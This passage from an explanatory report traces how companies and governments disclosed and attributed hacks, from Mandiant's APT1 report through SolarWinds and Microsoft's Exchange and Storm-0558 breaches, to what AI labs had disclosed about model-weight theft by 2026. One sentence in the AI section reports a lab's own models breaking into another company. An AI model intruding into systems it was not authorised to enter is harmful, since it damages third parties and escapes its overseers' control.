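The Washington Post was more reluctant to disclose its breach. On 1 February, Krebs on Security (2013), citing a former employee, reported that intruders had taken over at least three of the paper's servers and many of its desktop computers. The Post first said it had "nothing to share at this time", then confirmed the breach the next day in a front-page story. *Washington Post joins list of hacked US media* (2013) reports that company officials would not discuss how long the intrusion had lasted or where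 it came from.

Bloomberg News said hackers had tried to break in but had compromised no computers. Perlroth cited a person familiar with the company's internal investigation, who said the hackers had infected some employees' machines.

Four organisations disclosed attacks in four days, whereas two of Google's fellow victims had clearly identified themselves in the first weeks after its 2010 announcement. Perlroth gave Google some credit, telling WNYC Studios' *New York Times Gets Hacked* that there had been "a little change in the wind" since that announcement. In a later Times article, *Some Victims of Online Hacking Edge Into the Light*, she wrote that companies had noticed the praise Google received for its bravery. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gave a less flattering explanation, a "hide in the noise" effect in which one more announcement attracts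 little attention when many companies are making them.

Newspapers also had less to fear from disclosure than most companies. The Times had lost no customer data, and the attack suggested that its reporting had worried powerful people. A manufacturer that has lost its designs cannot present the theft as a credit to its work. The security blogger Gunnar Peterson joked to Krebs that being hacked by China might be a "perverse journalistic badge of honor". TheWrap's *N.Y. Times Attacked by Chinese Hackers* (2013) reports that Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher, told staff that the attack was meant to undermine the paper's journalism, so "we felt an obligation to be transparent about it".

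Most companies outside the media still kept quiet. Experts estimated that intruders had recently attacked more than a thousand companies, and Perlroth listed several large ones, including Exxon Mobil, BP and Coca-Cola, that refused to confirm press reports of attacks on them.

### What Mandiant published

On the night of 18 February 2013, less than three weeks after the Times's disclosure, Mandiant published a far more specific accusation. *APT1* (2013) attributed seven years of thefts to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The group, which Mandiant called APT1, was not the one that had broken into the Times. In January 2010, the month of Google's announcement, Mandiant had written that the Chinese government might authorise such activity but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". It now said it had the evidence to change that assessment.

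Companies paid Mandiant to investigate break-ins and remove intruders, and it combined what it had learned from their cases with what it saw on the intruders' servers. It did not name the victims. It had identified 2,551 domain names that the group used, but published only 2,046 because the others would have revealed who the victims were. The public could therefore learn about the thefts without any victim disclosing one.

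Mandiant counted 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The intruders took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, business plans and executives' emails. They kept their access for an average of 356 days across the 91 victims for which Mandiant could estimate an end date. In one case they kept it for almost five years. They took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. Mandiant considered these numbers a minimum because it saw only part of what the group did.

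#### From the victims to Shanghai

The intruders usually reached their victims through "hops", computers they had taken over in other countries. The standard objection to tracing an attack by its internet address is that the address may belong to a hijacked computer, and Shanghai Jiaotong University had raised this objection in 2010. Mandiant answered it by watching activity on the hops.

Over two years, Mandiant saw the intruders log in to these machines 1,905 times from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. In 97% of the sessions, the intruder's computer used a keyboard setting for simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

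HTRAN, a tool that forwards traffic from a hop to another computer, gave better evidence. The intruder has to type in that computer's address, so Mandiant could see where the traffic was going. Mandiant recorded 614 such addresses, and all but one belonged to four blocks of addresses in Shanghai. Two of those blocks served the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 has its headquarters.

An outsider could also have hijacked computers in Shanghai, but he would have had to use hundreds of addresses there for years, with Chinese settings, on machines where he did not expect to be watched. The evidence for a Chinese origin was therefore much stronger than any the public had seen about Aurora.

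#### From Shanghai to Unit 61398

Mandiant used public documents to connect the group to the unit. Academic papers and a former member's biography mentioned the unit as a place where people learned network security, covert communications and English. The unit recruited from university computer science departments. Mandiant also found an internal memo online from China Telecom, a state-owned company, that described the unit's request for fibre-optic connections. The memo identified Unit 61398 as the Second Bureau of the General Staff's Third Department, which handles signals intelligence. Mandiant estimated from the size of the unit's buildings that the unit employed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

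Mandiant then compared APT1 with the unit by mission, methods, scale, staff expertise, location and infrastructure, and found they matched on all six. It wrote that the only alternative was that a secret organisation with the same mission had been working for years "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

This part of the case is circumstantial, because the addresses led to city networks, not to the unit's buildings. In its summary, Mandiant also calls APT1 "likely government-sponsored" and the unit "similar" to it, but in its conclusion it states without qualification that the two are the same.

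#### The individuals

Mandiant also described three people by their online names, and had the most evidence about one called UglyGorilla. In January 2004 someone using that name asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October he registered a domain that the group later used in its attacks, and in 2007 he signed a piece of malware. In 2011 Anonymous published the accounts of a hacking website, including UglyGorilla's, which he had opened from one of the Shanghai address blocks. Another website gave his real name as Wang Dong.

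Mandiant had less evidence about the other two. One, DOTA, used a Shanghai mobile phone to receive a security code from Google, but Mandiant could not connect him to a real person. The other, SuperHard, was probably called Mei Qiang, but several people with that name and birth year had profiles online.

Mandiant was able to find such people partly because China blocked Facebook and Twitter. The intruders found it easiest to log in to those sites from the foreign computers they had hijacked, where Mandiant could see them.

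#### Why Mandiant published

With the report, Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, including domain names, file fingerprints and encryption certificates, and described over 40 malware families. Google had published no indicators in 2010. Mandiant's indicators let any company search its own network for APT1 without asking Mandiant or revealing that it suspected a breach.

Mandiant acknowledged that defensive techniques work better when intruders do not know about them, and that indicators lose their value soon after publication. It expected the unit to change its methods and become harder to track, and it expected reprisals from China. It published anyway because observers could dismiss such attacks as uncoordinated crime until someone firmly linked them to China. Its practical aim was to "temporarily increase the costs" of the unit's operations.

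Publishing the report may have harmed some of Mandiant's clients. Mandiant wrote that the intrusions at the 50 victims excluded from its average duration were either still going on or had no known end date. Any intruder still inside a network could learn from the report that somebody had been watching.

Mandiant also had a commercial interest in the report. It sold investigations and security software, its paying customers had received the indicators earlier, and the report directed other readers to a free Mandiant tool. Mandiant published the report a week before the security industry's largest annual conference. Virus Bulletin (2013), a trade publication, noted the timing but considered the report "far too detailed" to dismiss as publicity. The commercial interest is a good reason to check Mandiant's estimates of the group's size, but it matters less for the indicators, because other companies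 could look for the same traces in their own networks.

### The objections

Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security company Taia Global, published a critique within days, *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*. He was sure that China carried out "massive amounts of cyber espionage", but thought that Mandiant had not tested other explanations. Intelligence analysts test them with a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They list every plausible explanation and compare each piece of evidence with all of them, because evidence that fits several equally well does not help them choose between those explanations. They try to disprove explanations instead of looking for support for the one they favour.

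Carr argued that the unit's presence in Pudong proved little, because more than five million people lived there. *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?* (Carr, 2013) suggested that foreign intelligence services or professional hackers might be working from China, or through Chinese servers, to mislead investigators.

Some readers replied, as Mandiant had argued, that China policed its internet too closely for anyone to run such a large operation from Shanghai without the government's knowledge. This is a reasonable argument against the theory that foreigners were responsible, but a government can tolerate hackers without giving them orders. Another reader thought a civilian agency such as the Ministry of State Security was a better suspect than the army, since some groups that Mandiant tracked had spied on dissidents and journalists. Mandiant's evidence was weakest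 at ruling out such alternatives, because another Chinese agency or a contractor in Shanghai could have left many of the same traces.

Carr then spoke to three Mandiant executives and softened his criticism a little. He wrote in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (Carr, 2013) that they had considered some alternatives, though not rigorously enough for such a serious conclusion. He also listed factual mistakes. Mandiant had called Hebei a borough of Shanghai, when it is a province hundreds of miles away. Carr said that the 12-storey building Mandiant had used to estimate the unit's staff numbers was its pre-school. If he was right about the building, the mistake weakens the estimate of the unit's size, but not the evidence from the hops.

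Carr also made mistakes. He wrote that Mandiant had placed an address registered to UglyGorilla "across the river" from the unit, but Mandiant had used those words about a web design company linked to a different email address. He also said Mandiant had assumed that an address in Ohio was fake, and objected that it existed. Mandiant had argued that the person who gave the address did not live there, because he misspelled the town's name and added a Chinese telephone prefix.

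Other critics accepted that the Chinese state was involved but thought Mandiant had exaggerated. The Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and Cybersecurity* (2013) estimated that 20 to 30 people could have run everything Mandiant documented, with the "assent or direct orders of some part of the Chinese government". Thinkst (2013), a security research company, worried that if this level of proof became the standard for accusing a state, rival theories about the next attack could all meet it.

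The Chinese government rejected the report, and foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei called its accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". The defence ministry argued that hacking attacks had no agreed international definition and that the report had wrongly treated everyday online information gathering as spying. According to VOA, an editorial by the state news agency Xinhua called the report "amateurish" and said that hackers usually routed their attacks through other countries. Xinhua's point applies to simple address tracing, but not to the HTRAN evidence, which showed where the traffic went after it left the hops.

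Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, called Mandiant's findings "essentially correct", and her counterpart in the House said they matched what his committee had been seeing. Both had access to classified information, so their support carries some weight, but neither published any evidence.

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies. One was Wang Dong, also known as UglyGorilla, and the indictment placed him in Unit 61398. An indictment is an untested accusation, but prosecutors, who have much greater investigative powers than Mandiant, had reached the same conclusion about both Wang and the unit.

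### How the intruders reacted

APT1 reacted within a day, according to a presentation by FireEye (2014), the security company that bought Mandiant. On 19 February the group stopped using its domains, changed their registration records and removed tools from victims' networks. It also planted new back doors, so it evidently planned to return.

In May 2013 The New York Times asked Mandiant to study APT1's activity. The resulting article, which a university mailing list circulated as *hackers resume attacks*, reported that APT1 had gradually begun attacking the same victims again from new servers and was working at 60% to 70% of its earlier level. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reported that both APT1 and APT12 had resumed full operations by April 2014.

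In its next annual report, Mandiant called the exposure of the two groups a "unique opportunity" to see whether revelations could lead to a diplomatic solution, and concluded that so far they had not, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). Mandiant found that both groups had waited longer than usual before resuming work and had then moved to new infrastructure.

Mandiant, which had exposed these groups, also measured their activity before and after exposure. Its measurements probably overstate the pause. A group that changes its servers and malware becomes harder to recognise, as McAfee had found with Shady RAT, so some of the missing 30% to 40% of activity in May 2013 may have been activity Mandiant could no longer identify. The evidence of a recovery is more reliable, because Mandiant had little reason to invent evidence that its report had failed to stop the group.

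### Did naming China reduce the hacking?

A larger fall in intrusions began in mid-2014, and activity then stayed low, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were on the networks of American organisations. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years. FireEye's report includes a monthly graph, but its text gives no percentage.

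FireEye drew on its own investigations and on data from its security products. It had 3,100 customers in 67 countries by 2015, according to Weedon (2015), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. This gave it a wide view but not a representative sample, and it would have missed intruders who had learned to avoid its products. But a company that sells protection against Chinese hackers gains little from announcing that Chinese hacking has declined, which makes the finding easier to believe.

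FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In several cases they collected passwords or prepared files for removal, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Laura Galante, its head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that the company still saw break-ins but not "data theft at such a volume as before".

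Many people credited an agreement of 25 September 2015, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It would presumably have prohibited stealing source code to help a Chinese competitor, but not searching a list of surveillance orders for the names of suspected spies.

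The order of events shows that the agreement did not start the decline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a campaign against corrupt officials |
| 18 February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report on APT1 |
| 27 February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new central body for internet security |
| 19 May 2014 | The United States charges five PLA officers |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count of intrusions begins to fall |
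| August 2014 | The United States charges a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen military aircraft designs |
| 1 April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious cyber attacks |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi reach their agreement |
| 31 December 2015 | China reorganises the PLA and its cyber forces |

The fall began more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop before Xi's visit to Washington and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the visit. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions.

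The timing also gives little support to the idea that Mandiant's report caused the decline, which began about sixteen months after publication, when APT1 had already recovered. The indictment fits better, since it came only weeks before the decline. FireEye wrote that the charges and the threat of sanctions "may have prompted Beijing to reconsider". That caution is warranted, because the timing fits Xi's domestic campaign equally well. Xi was punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and military hackers who stole secrets to sell would have been an obvious target.

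FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, the exposure of Chinese operations, and pressure from the US government, but did not try to separate their effects. It also had an interest in crediting exposure, since its subsidiary Mandiant had written the best-known report exposing such operations.

Publication may have worked mainly through the other two causes. FireEye argued that the disclosures of early 2013 gave American officials the public support they needed to confront China. Officials had little time to use that support, because Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to American spying from June 2013. Still, the government had imposed no penalty for Aurora in 2010, and in 2014 it charged a man whom Mandiant had already publicly named. Prosecutors could have found him without Mandiant, so this at most suggests that publication helped.

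An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, offered a different explanation. It suggested that Xi may not have known everything his hackers were doing, and that American exposure helped him identify and stop the unauthorised thefts. The article called this less a story of "coercion" than of "cooperation". If so, the exposure worked because Xi already wanted more control over his hackers, and it might achieve nothing against a government that had ordered the theft and was satisfied with it.

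FireEye's observations of individual groups show the direct effects of exposure more clearly. One group used much the same tools from 2009 until late 2014, when a published report described one of them. The group then replaced many of its tools, and some of the new ones were better at avoiding detection. Another group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its methods. A third apparently stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014, but it kept using hijacked computers in the United States and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

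## FireEye and Microsoft disclose attacks on themselves and their customers, 2020 to 2024

On 8 December 2020 FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Unlike the source code stolen from Google, these tools were ready to use, as model weights would be. FireEye did much more than Google to help other organisations, releasing hundreds of ways to detect the stolen tools along with its announcement.

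### FireEye tells the NSA, then the public

FireEye noticed the intruders in late November, when an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. The employee had not registered it. Kevin Mandia, by then FireEye's chief executive, told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) that more than 100 staff worked on the investigation almost around the clock. The intruders had been in the network for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

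Mandia went to the NSA just before Thanksgiving, about two weeks before the public announcement. He already suspected Russian foreign intelligence and was sure that FireEye was not the first victim, but he had heard nothing from anyone else. "The silence was deafening," he recalled in Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). The visit was apparently voluntary. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021), he said he knew of no general rule requiring security firms to share threat information with the government. FireEye decided case by case, considering how advanced the techniques were, whether a state was probably responsible and whether the attack could disrupt critical infrastructure.

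The stolen tools belonged to FireEye's "red team", which attacked clients' networks at their request to find weaknesses. The tools ranged from simple scripts to complete frameworks similar to Metasploit. FireEye (2020) wrote that many were already public and that none contained a zero-day, so it did not expect the theft to make the intruders much more capable. It did not know whether the intruders meant to use the tools or publish them.

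FireEye also filed a notice with the SEC that day (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2020). FireEye said the intruders had mainly looked for information about certain government customers. It had seen no evidence "at this point in our investigation" that they had taken data from the main systems that held customer information, and it promised to contact any affected customers.

### Detection rules for stolen property

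The countermeasures were mostly rules that common security programs could use to recognise the stolen tools. FireEye released more than 300 at first and later more than 500. It also listed the software flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could fix them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pointed defenders to the material in an alert, *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). Palo Alto Networks, a competitor that was adding the protections to its own products, wrote that FireEye had gone "beyond what was required – and what companies have done in the past".

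FireEye could publish rules for detecting the stolen tools because it still had the originals, knew which ones the intruders had taken, and knew that an attack tool leaves recognisable traces on the computers it attacks. Google could not have done the same for its password system, because someone who reads stolen source code leaves no trace on anyone else's network. Publishing the rules gave attackers little help, since the tools relied on known methods.

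Nobody is known to have used the stolen tools in the first months. CISA had received no reports of misuse when it issued its alert, and Mandia told Congress on 26 February 2021 that FireEye had seen none. Misuse could have gone unrecognized, however, because a capable intruder could change a tool until the published rules no longer matched it, and an attack with one of the public tools would not show that the attacker had got it from FireEye. The rules may have made the tools less attractive, or the intruders may never have needed them.

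FireEye told the public less about who was responsible than Mandia privately believed. It announced only that the attacker was "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities", based on the attacker's discipline and on techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. FireEye blamed a state without naming it, the reverse of Google's 2010 statement, which named China but did not say its government was responsible. FireEye's attribution therefore does not fit neatly into the four levels.

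### The SolarWinds campaign

When FireEye announced the attack, it did not know how the intruders had got in. It kept investigating and took apart the software on one of its servers, a network monitoring product called Orion made by the Texas company SolarWinds. FireEye found a back door hidden in Orion's official updates. It told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public the next day.

The back door was hard to notice because customers had installed it themselves, through altered updates that SolarWinds had digitally signed and offered on its website from March 2020. The malicious code waited up to two weeks, then contacted the intruders' server with traffic that looked like Orion's own. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) described this in detail and came with signatures for detecting the back door.

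Defenders could act on the second announcement immediately. By 14 December CISA had ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion products. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy triggered a feature in the malware that made it stop working, although this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. About 18,000 customers had received the altered software, but only nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies suffered a further intrusion, according to CyberScoop.

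Mandia said that victims had not known about the intrusion until law enforcement or a business partner told them. The campaign had by then gone on for most of a year, so FireEye's investigation probably shortened it considerably. Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, said Mandia's early visit had helped the agency to uncover technical details, including the weakness at the root of the SolarWinds incident, and to end the campaign. Mandia testified that FireEye's own engineers had found the back door. Both organisations may have contributed, but each had reason to emphasise its own part.

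FireEye took a risk with other people's networks by going public before it understood the break-in. From 8 to 13 December, the intruders knew that FireEye had discovered them, but SolarWinds' other customers did not yet know about the attack. The intruders could have used those five days to hide. FireEye could hardly have weighed this risk properly, because it did not yet know that thousands of others had the same weakness.

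### Washington names Russia

The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued by the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA on 5 January 2021, described the intruder as "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April, 128 days after FireEye's first announcement, the US government formally named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as the intruder and said it had high confidence in the attribution. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official presented this as an update of the January assessment.

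Unlike Aurora, this intrusion led to a public penalty. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) announced sanctions on six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, and the expulsion of ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission. The measures also responded to Russian interference in the 2020 election, so we can't tell how much of the penalty was for SolarWinds. On the same day, three US agencies published an advisory on the flaws that the SVR was exploiting, so defenders knew which flaws to fix as well as who was exploiting them.

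FireEye left it to the government to name the attacker. Two weeks after the company's first announcement, Mandia said in an interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2020) that the attack was "very consistent with what Russia could do" but that a Chinese group might also be capable of it. FireEye's SolarWinds report did not attribute the campaign to APT29, a common name for the SVR's hackers, until a note in May 2022.

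### What it cost FireEye

FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8% after it disclosed that it had been hacked (Sebenius, 2020). By 23 December they had reached a five-year high (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2020). The company then announced record quarterly revenue of $248 million, and Mandia told analysts that the SolarWinds discovery had brought in more customers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

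Few other victims could expect such a recovery. FireEye sold investigations, and it had shown its skill by finding the back door while investigating its own network. Had it never found the back door, investors would have remembered only that a security company had failed to protect itself. Mandia did not think companies usually benefited from disclosing attacks. "There's not a carrot for the company that goes public," he said in 2021. He wanted companies to be able to report intrusions quickly and confidentially, with protection from lawsuits. He also thought the rules for sharing technical information should be separate from those for disclosing incidents.

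FireEye also faced questions about two free tools it had released in 2019, which automated the theft of encryption keys from a Microsoft login system. Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that the SolarWinds intruders had used the same technique and asked whom FireEye had warned. The company replied that it had made no formal report to the government because it considered this a technique, not a vulnerability. It had raised the matter informally with a Microsoft employee and at conferences.

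### Microsoft names Hafnium

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed attacks on organisations that ran Exchange Server, its email software, on their own machines. The attackers exploited four zero-days that let them get into a server, read email and install a web shell, a small program for controlling the server from outside. Microsoft released fixes the same day and attributed the attacks to a group it called Hafnium.

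Microsoft's *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2021) described Hafnium as state-sponsored and operating from China. In a separate technical post, Microsoft (2021) said it had high confidence in this attribution, based on the group's victims and methods. It did not name a unit or publish evidence like Mandiant's on APT1. Microsoft counted this as its eighth disclosure of state-backed hacking in twelve months.

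Several security firms had known about the Microsoft Exchange Server flaws for weeks. The dates below come mainly from KrebsOnSecurity (2021) and TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2020 | DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm, discovers the most serious flaw |
| 3 January 2021 | Earliest attack later identified by the US firm Volexity |
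| 5 January | DEVCORE reports two flaws to Microsoft |
| 27 January | Dubex, a Danish firm, reports attacks to Microsoft |
| 2 February | Volexity also reports attacks |
| 18 February | Microsoft confirms that it plans to release fixes on 9 March |
| 26–27 February | Attackers begin scanning for and breaking into servers worldwide |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the fixes a week early and names Hafnium |
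| 3 March | Attackers have broken into tens of thousands of servers |
| 9 March | About 100,000 of 400,000 servers still lack the fixes |
| 12 March | About 82,000 servers still lack them |

Microsoft briefed US agencies, but most of its customers heard nothing before 2 March. Even Dubex, which had reported attacks, got no real confirmation of the zero-day before the fix came out. Microsoft knew for almost five weeks that attackers were breaking into Exchange servers. If it had warned customers during that time, they could have disconnected their servers or watched them more closely. But the warning would also have told other hackers where to look before a fix existed. Microsoft had faced the same choice over the Internet Explorer flaw in 2009.

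When Microsoft disclosed the attacks, it gave defenders file fingerprints, the names and locations of web shells, and commands for searching a server's logs. Over the next two weeks it added a script that automated the search, advice for organisations that could not install the fixes yet, and a tool for those without security staff. The fixes did not remove existing web shells, so customers had to search for intruders as well as update.

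The disclosure seems to have done Microsoft little harm beyond criticism that the company was slow. Its cloud email service was unaffected, and some readers of KrebsOnSecurity suspected that the episode would push customers towards that service.

### Did disclosure speed up the attacks?

The worldwide attacks began three or four days before Microsoft's announcement, so the announcement cannot have started the rush. Tyler Hudak, an incident responder, told SC Media that attacks had been very focused until they moved "to a much larger scale" on 27 February. HealthITSecurity's *APT Hackers Targeting Unpatched, On-Prem Microsoft Exchange Servers* reports that the security firm ESET found several groups had details of the flaws before 2 March, so they could not have worked them out from the fixes.

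A leak from the private exchanges about the flaws is a more likely explanation. DEVCORE had sent Microsoft a working demonstration of the attack that used the password "orange", and researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the same password in a few of the web shells installed during the rush. DEVCORE searched its systems and found no sign of a break-in. Microsoft, which was still investigating, said it had seen no indication of a leak on its side. Software makers often tell selected customers and partners about serious flaws shortly before releasing a fix, so the details could also have leaked through one of them.

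A late leak would not explain the January attacks, which began two days before DEVCORE wrote to Microsoft. Somebody may have found the flaws independently or obtained DEVCORE's work in some other way. Nobody knows how the attackers guessed that they had little time left before the fixes came out. Palo Alto Networks reported that Microsoft told DEVCORE on 27 February that the fixes were almost ready, but the timing may be a coincidence.

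The announcement probably sped up a second wave of attacks. ESET saw many more groups attacking servers the day after the fixes came out, and its researcher Matthieu Faou thought they were racing to break in before most customers had updated. By 10 March the firm had counted at least ten groups. Some of them may have studied the fixes to learn what the flaws were, as attackers commonly do. Microsoft had predicted this race in its announcement. It could have avoided the race only by leaving the flaws unfixed, when attackers were already exploiting them on a huge scale.

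Attackers could use the fixes and the technical details, but not the name Hafnium. Microsoft could have released the fixes and details without the name, and the race between attackers and defenders would not have changed much. Naming China may have helped by making officials and executives pay attention, and within two days the White House's national security adviser was urging people to install the fixes. But a flaw in such widely used software would probably have got that attention anyway.

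On 2 March Microsoft called the attacks "limited and targeted" and identified Hafnium as the main attacker. This was probably true of January, but by the time Microsoft published it, several groups were breaking into servers on a wide scale. An administrator at a small firm or a school could have read the description and concluded that there was no hurry. On 5 March Microsoft added a note at the top of its technical post that many other attackers were exploiting the flaws.

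### The joint attribution of July 2021

Governments took longer than Microsoft to accuse China. On 19 July 2021, 139 days after Microsoft's announcement, the United States attributed the Exchange attacks with high confidence to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO criticised China the same day, but their accusations differed. The EU declared only that the attacks had come from Chinese territory and urged the Chinese authorities to act, which is close to what Google had written in 2010.

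The United States announced no sanctions for the Exchange attacks, although it had imposed them on Russia three months earlier. That day it published charges against four Chinese citizens, three of them intelligence officers, but over a different hacking campaign. China denied responsibility. By July the attribution was of little use to people defending Exchange servers, because Microsoft had given them technical information in March. It mattered mainly because so many governments were now willing to criticise China together.

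### A stolen signing key and a wrong explanation

On 11 July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a group based in China, which it called Storm-0558, had broken into email accounts at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The group used a signing key stolen from Microsoft. Microsoft's servers use such keys to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone with a key can forge passes. This key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks allowed the group to use it to open business and government email too.

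Security staff at the US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion on 15 June when they noticed unusual access to the department's mailboxes. They told Microsoft the next day. They could see the activity because the department paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed logs. Microsoft blocked the forged authentication tokens, contacted the affected organisations directly and went public 25 days after the department's warning. Other customers had no patch to install, and those without the extra logs had little chance of checking whether they had been affected. A week after the disclosure, following pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed to provide more of these logs at no extra charge.

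In September 2023 Microsoft explained how the group had probably obtained the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a saved copy of the computer's memory, had accidentally included the key. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the intruders could have reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs to prove the theft, but called this the most probable route. Microsoft's title for the post used the word "results" to describe its major investigations, and many readers took the matter as settled.

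Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. In November 2023, it acknowledged this to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the US government. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft corrected the public post on 12 March 2024, six months after publishing it, and only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

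A company's first explanation of a break-in is often wrong, and readers can forgive that if the company corrects it quickly. Microsoft updated its account of Hafnium within three days, in the post people were already reading. In 2010 iDefense withdrew its claim about PDF files within days. With Storm-0558, Microsoft left a theory uncorrected for months after telling the board it was inaccurate. Customers could meanwhile believe that Microsoft had found and closed the hole, when it did not know how the key had got out and so could not be sure it would not happen again.

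FireEye avoided this problem in December 2020 by offering no theory of the break-in until it had found the back door. It first reported what the intruders had taken and what it had not yet seen. Microsoft could have avoided the problem in September 2023 by saying that it had only a leading theory and had not found the file the theory depended on.

The board published its review in April 2024 and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before 2023. The board counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and listed the late correction among the reasons. In June, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for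 every problem the board identified. The review damaged Microsoft's reputation far more than its own announcement had, but much of the criticism concerned failures that would have been just as serious if the company had not disclosed the intrusion.

The review also reports that, after Microsoft's disclosure, Google's threat researchers linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which had broken into Google in 2009, and to the 2011 theft at RSA. The board did not publish the evidence, and the link does not necessarily mean that the people who broke into Google were still at work fourteen years later.

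## What AI companies have disclosed and what they must report, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier lab had publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights. AI companies had disclosed hackers misusing their models, rivals copying their models' abilities, and one lab's own models breaking into another company. American state laws on AI incidents generally did not require a lab to report a theft of its weights until someone was harmed.

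### The record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it did not conclude that weights were safe. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than the models anyone can download. They attract intruders ranging from amateurs to states. AI data centres might be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and some protections, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years to put in place.

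The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights. A theft becomes a confirmed case only if the lab notices it, works out what the thief copied, and admits it. Symantec took years to realise that intruders had taken its source code, and DuPont publicly denied a break-in that its own emails described.

Weights have also leaked from less closely guarded projects. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, announced a break-in at its code repositories, and the weights of its image generator soon circulated online. In March 2023 somebody posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. The NovelAI case is arguably an exception to the finding of Bengio and colleagues, though the thief gained far less than a theft from a frontier lab would have yielded, because NovelAI had built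 its image generator on a model that was already free to download.

The closest case in 2026 may be Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), a criminal group stole billing records and login secrets in a breach that the company discovered on 6 October. On 24 October, intruders used a hacked cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and gained access to "datasets and other AI-related data". That phrase could include a customer's own model, but it does not establish that anyone took weights.

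### What the White House alleged in April 2026

Some accounts of a White House accusation against China suggest that Chinese hackers had stolen American models outright. The accusation came in a memo that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that morning that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. The House Select Committee on China's press release *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026) also described campaigns "to steal artificial intelligence models".

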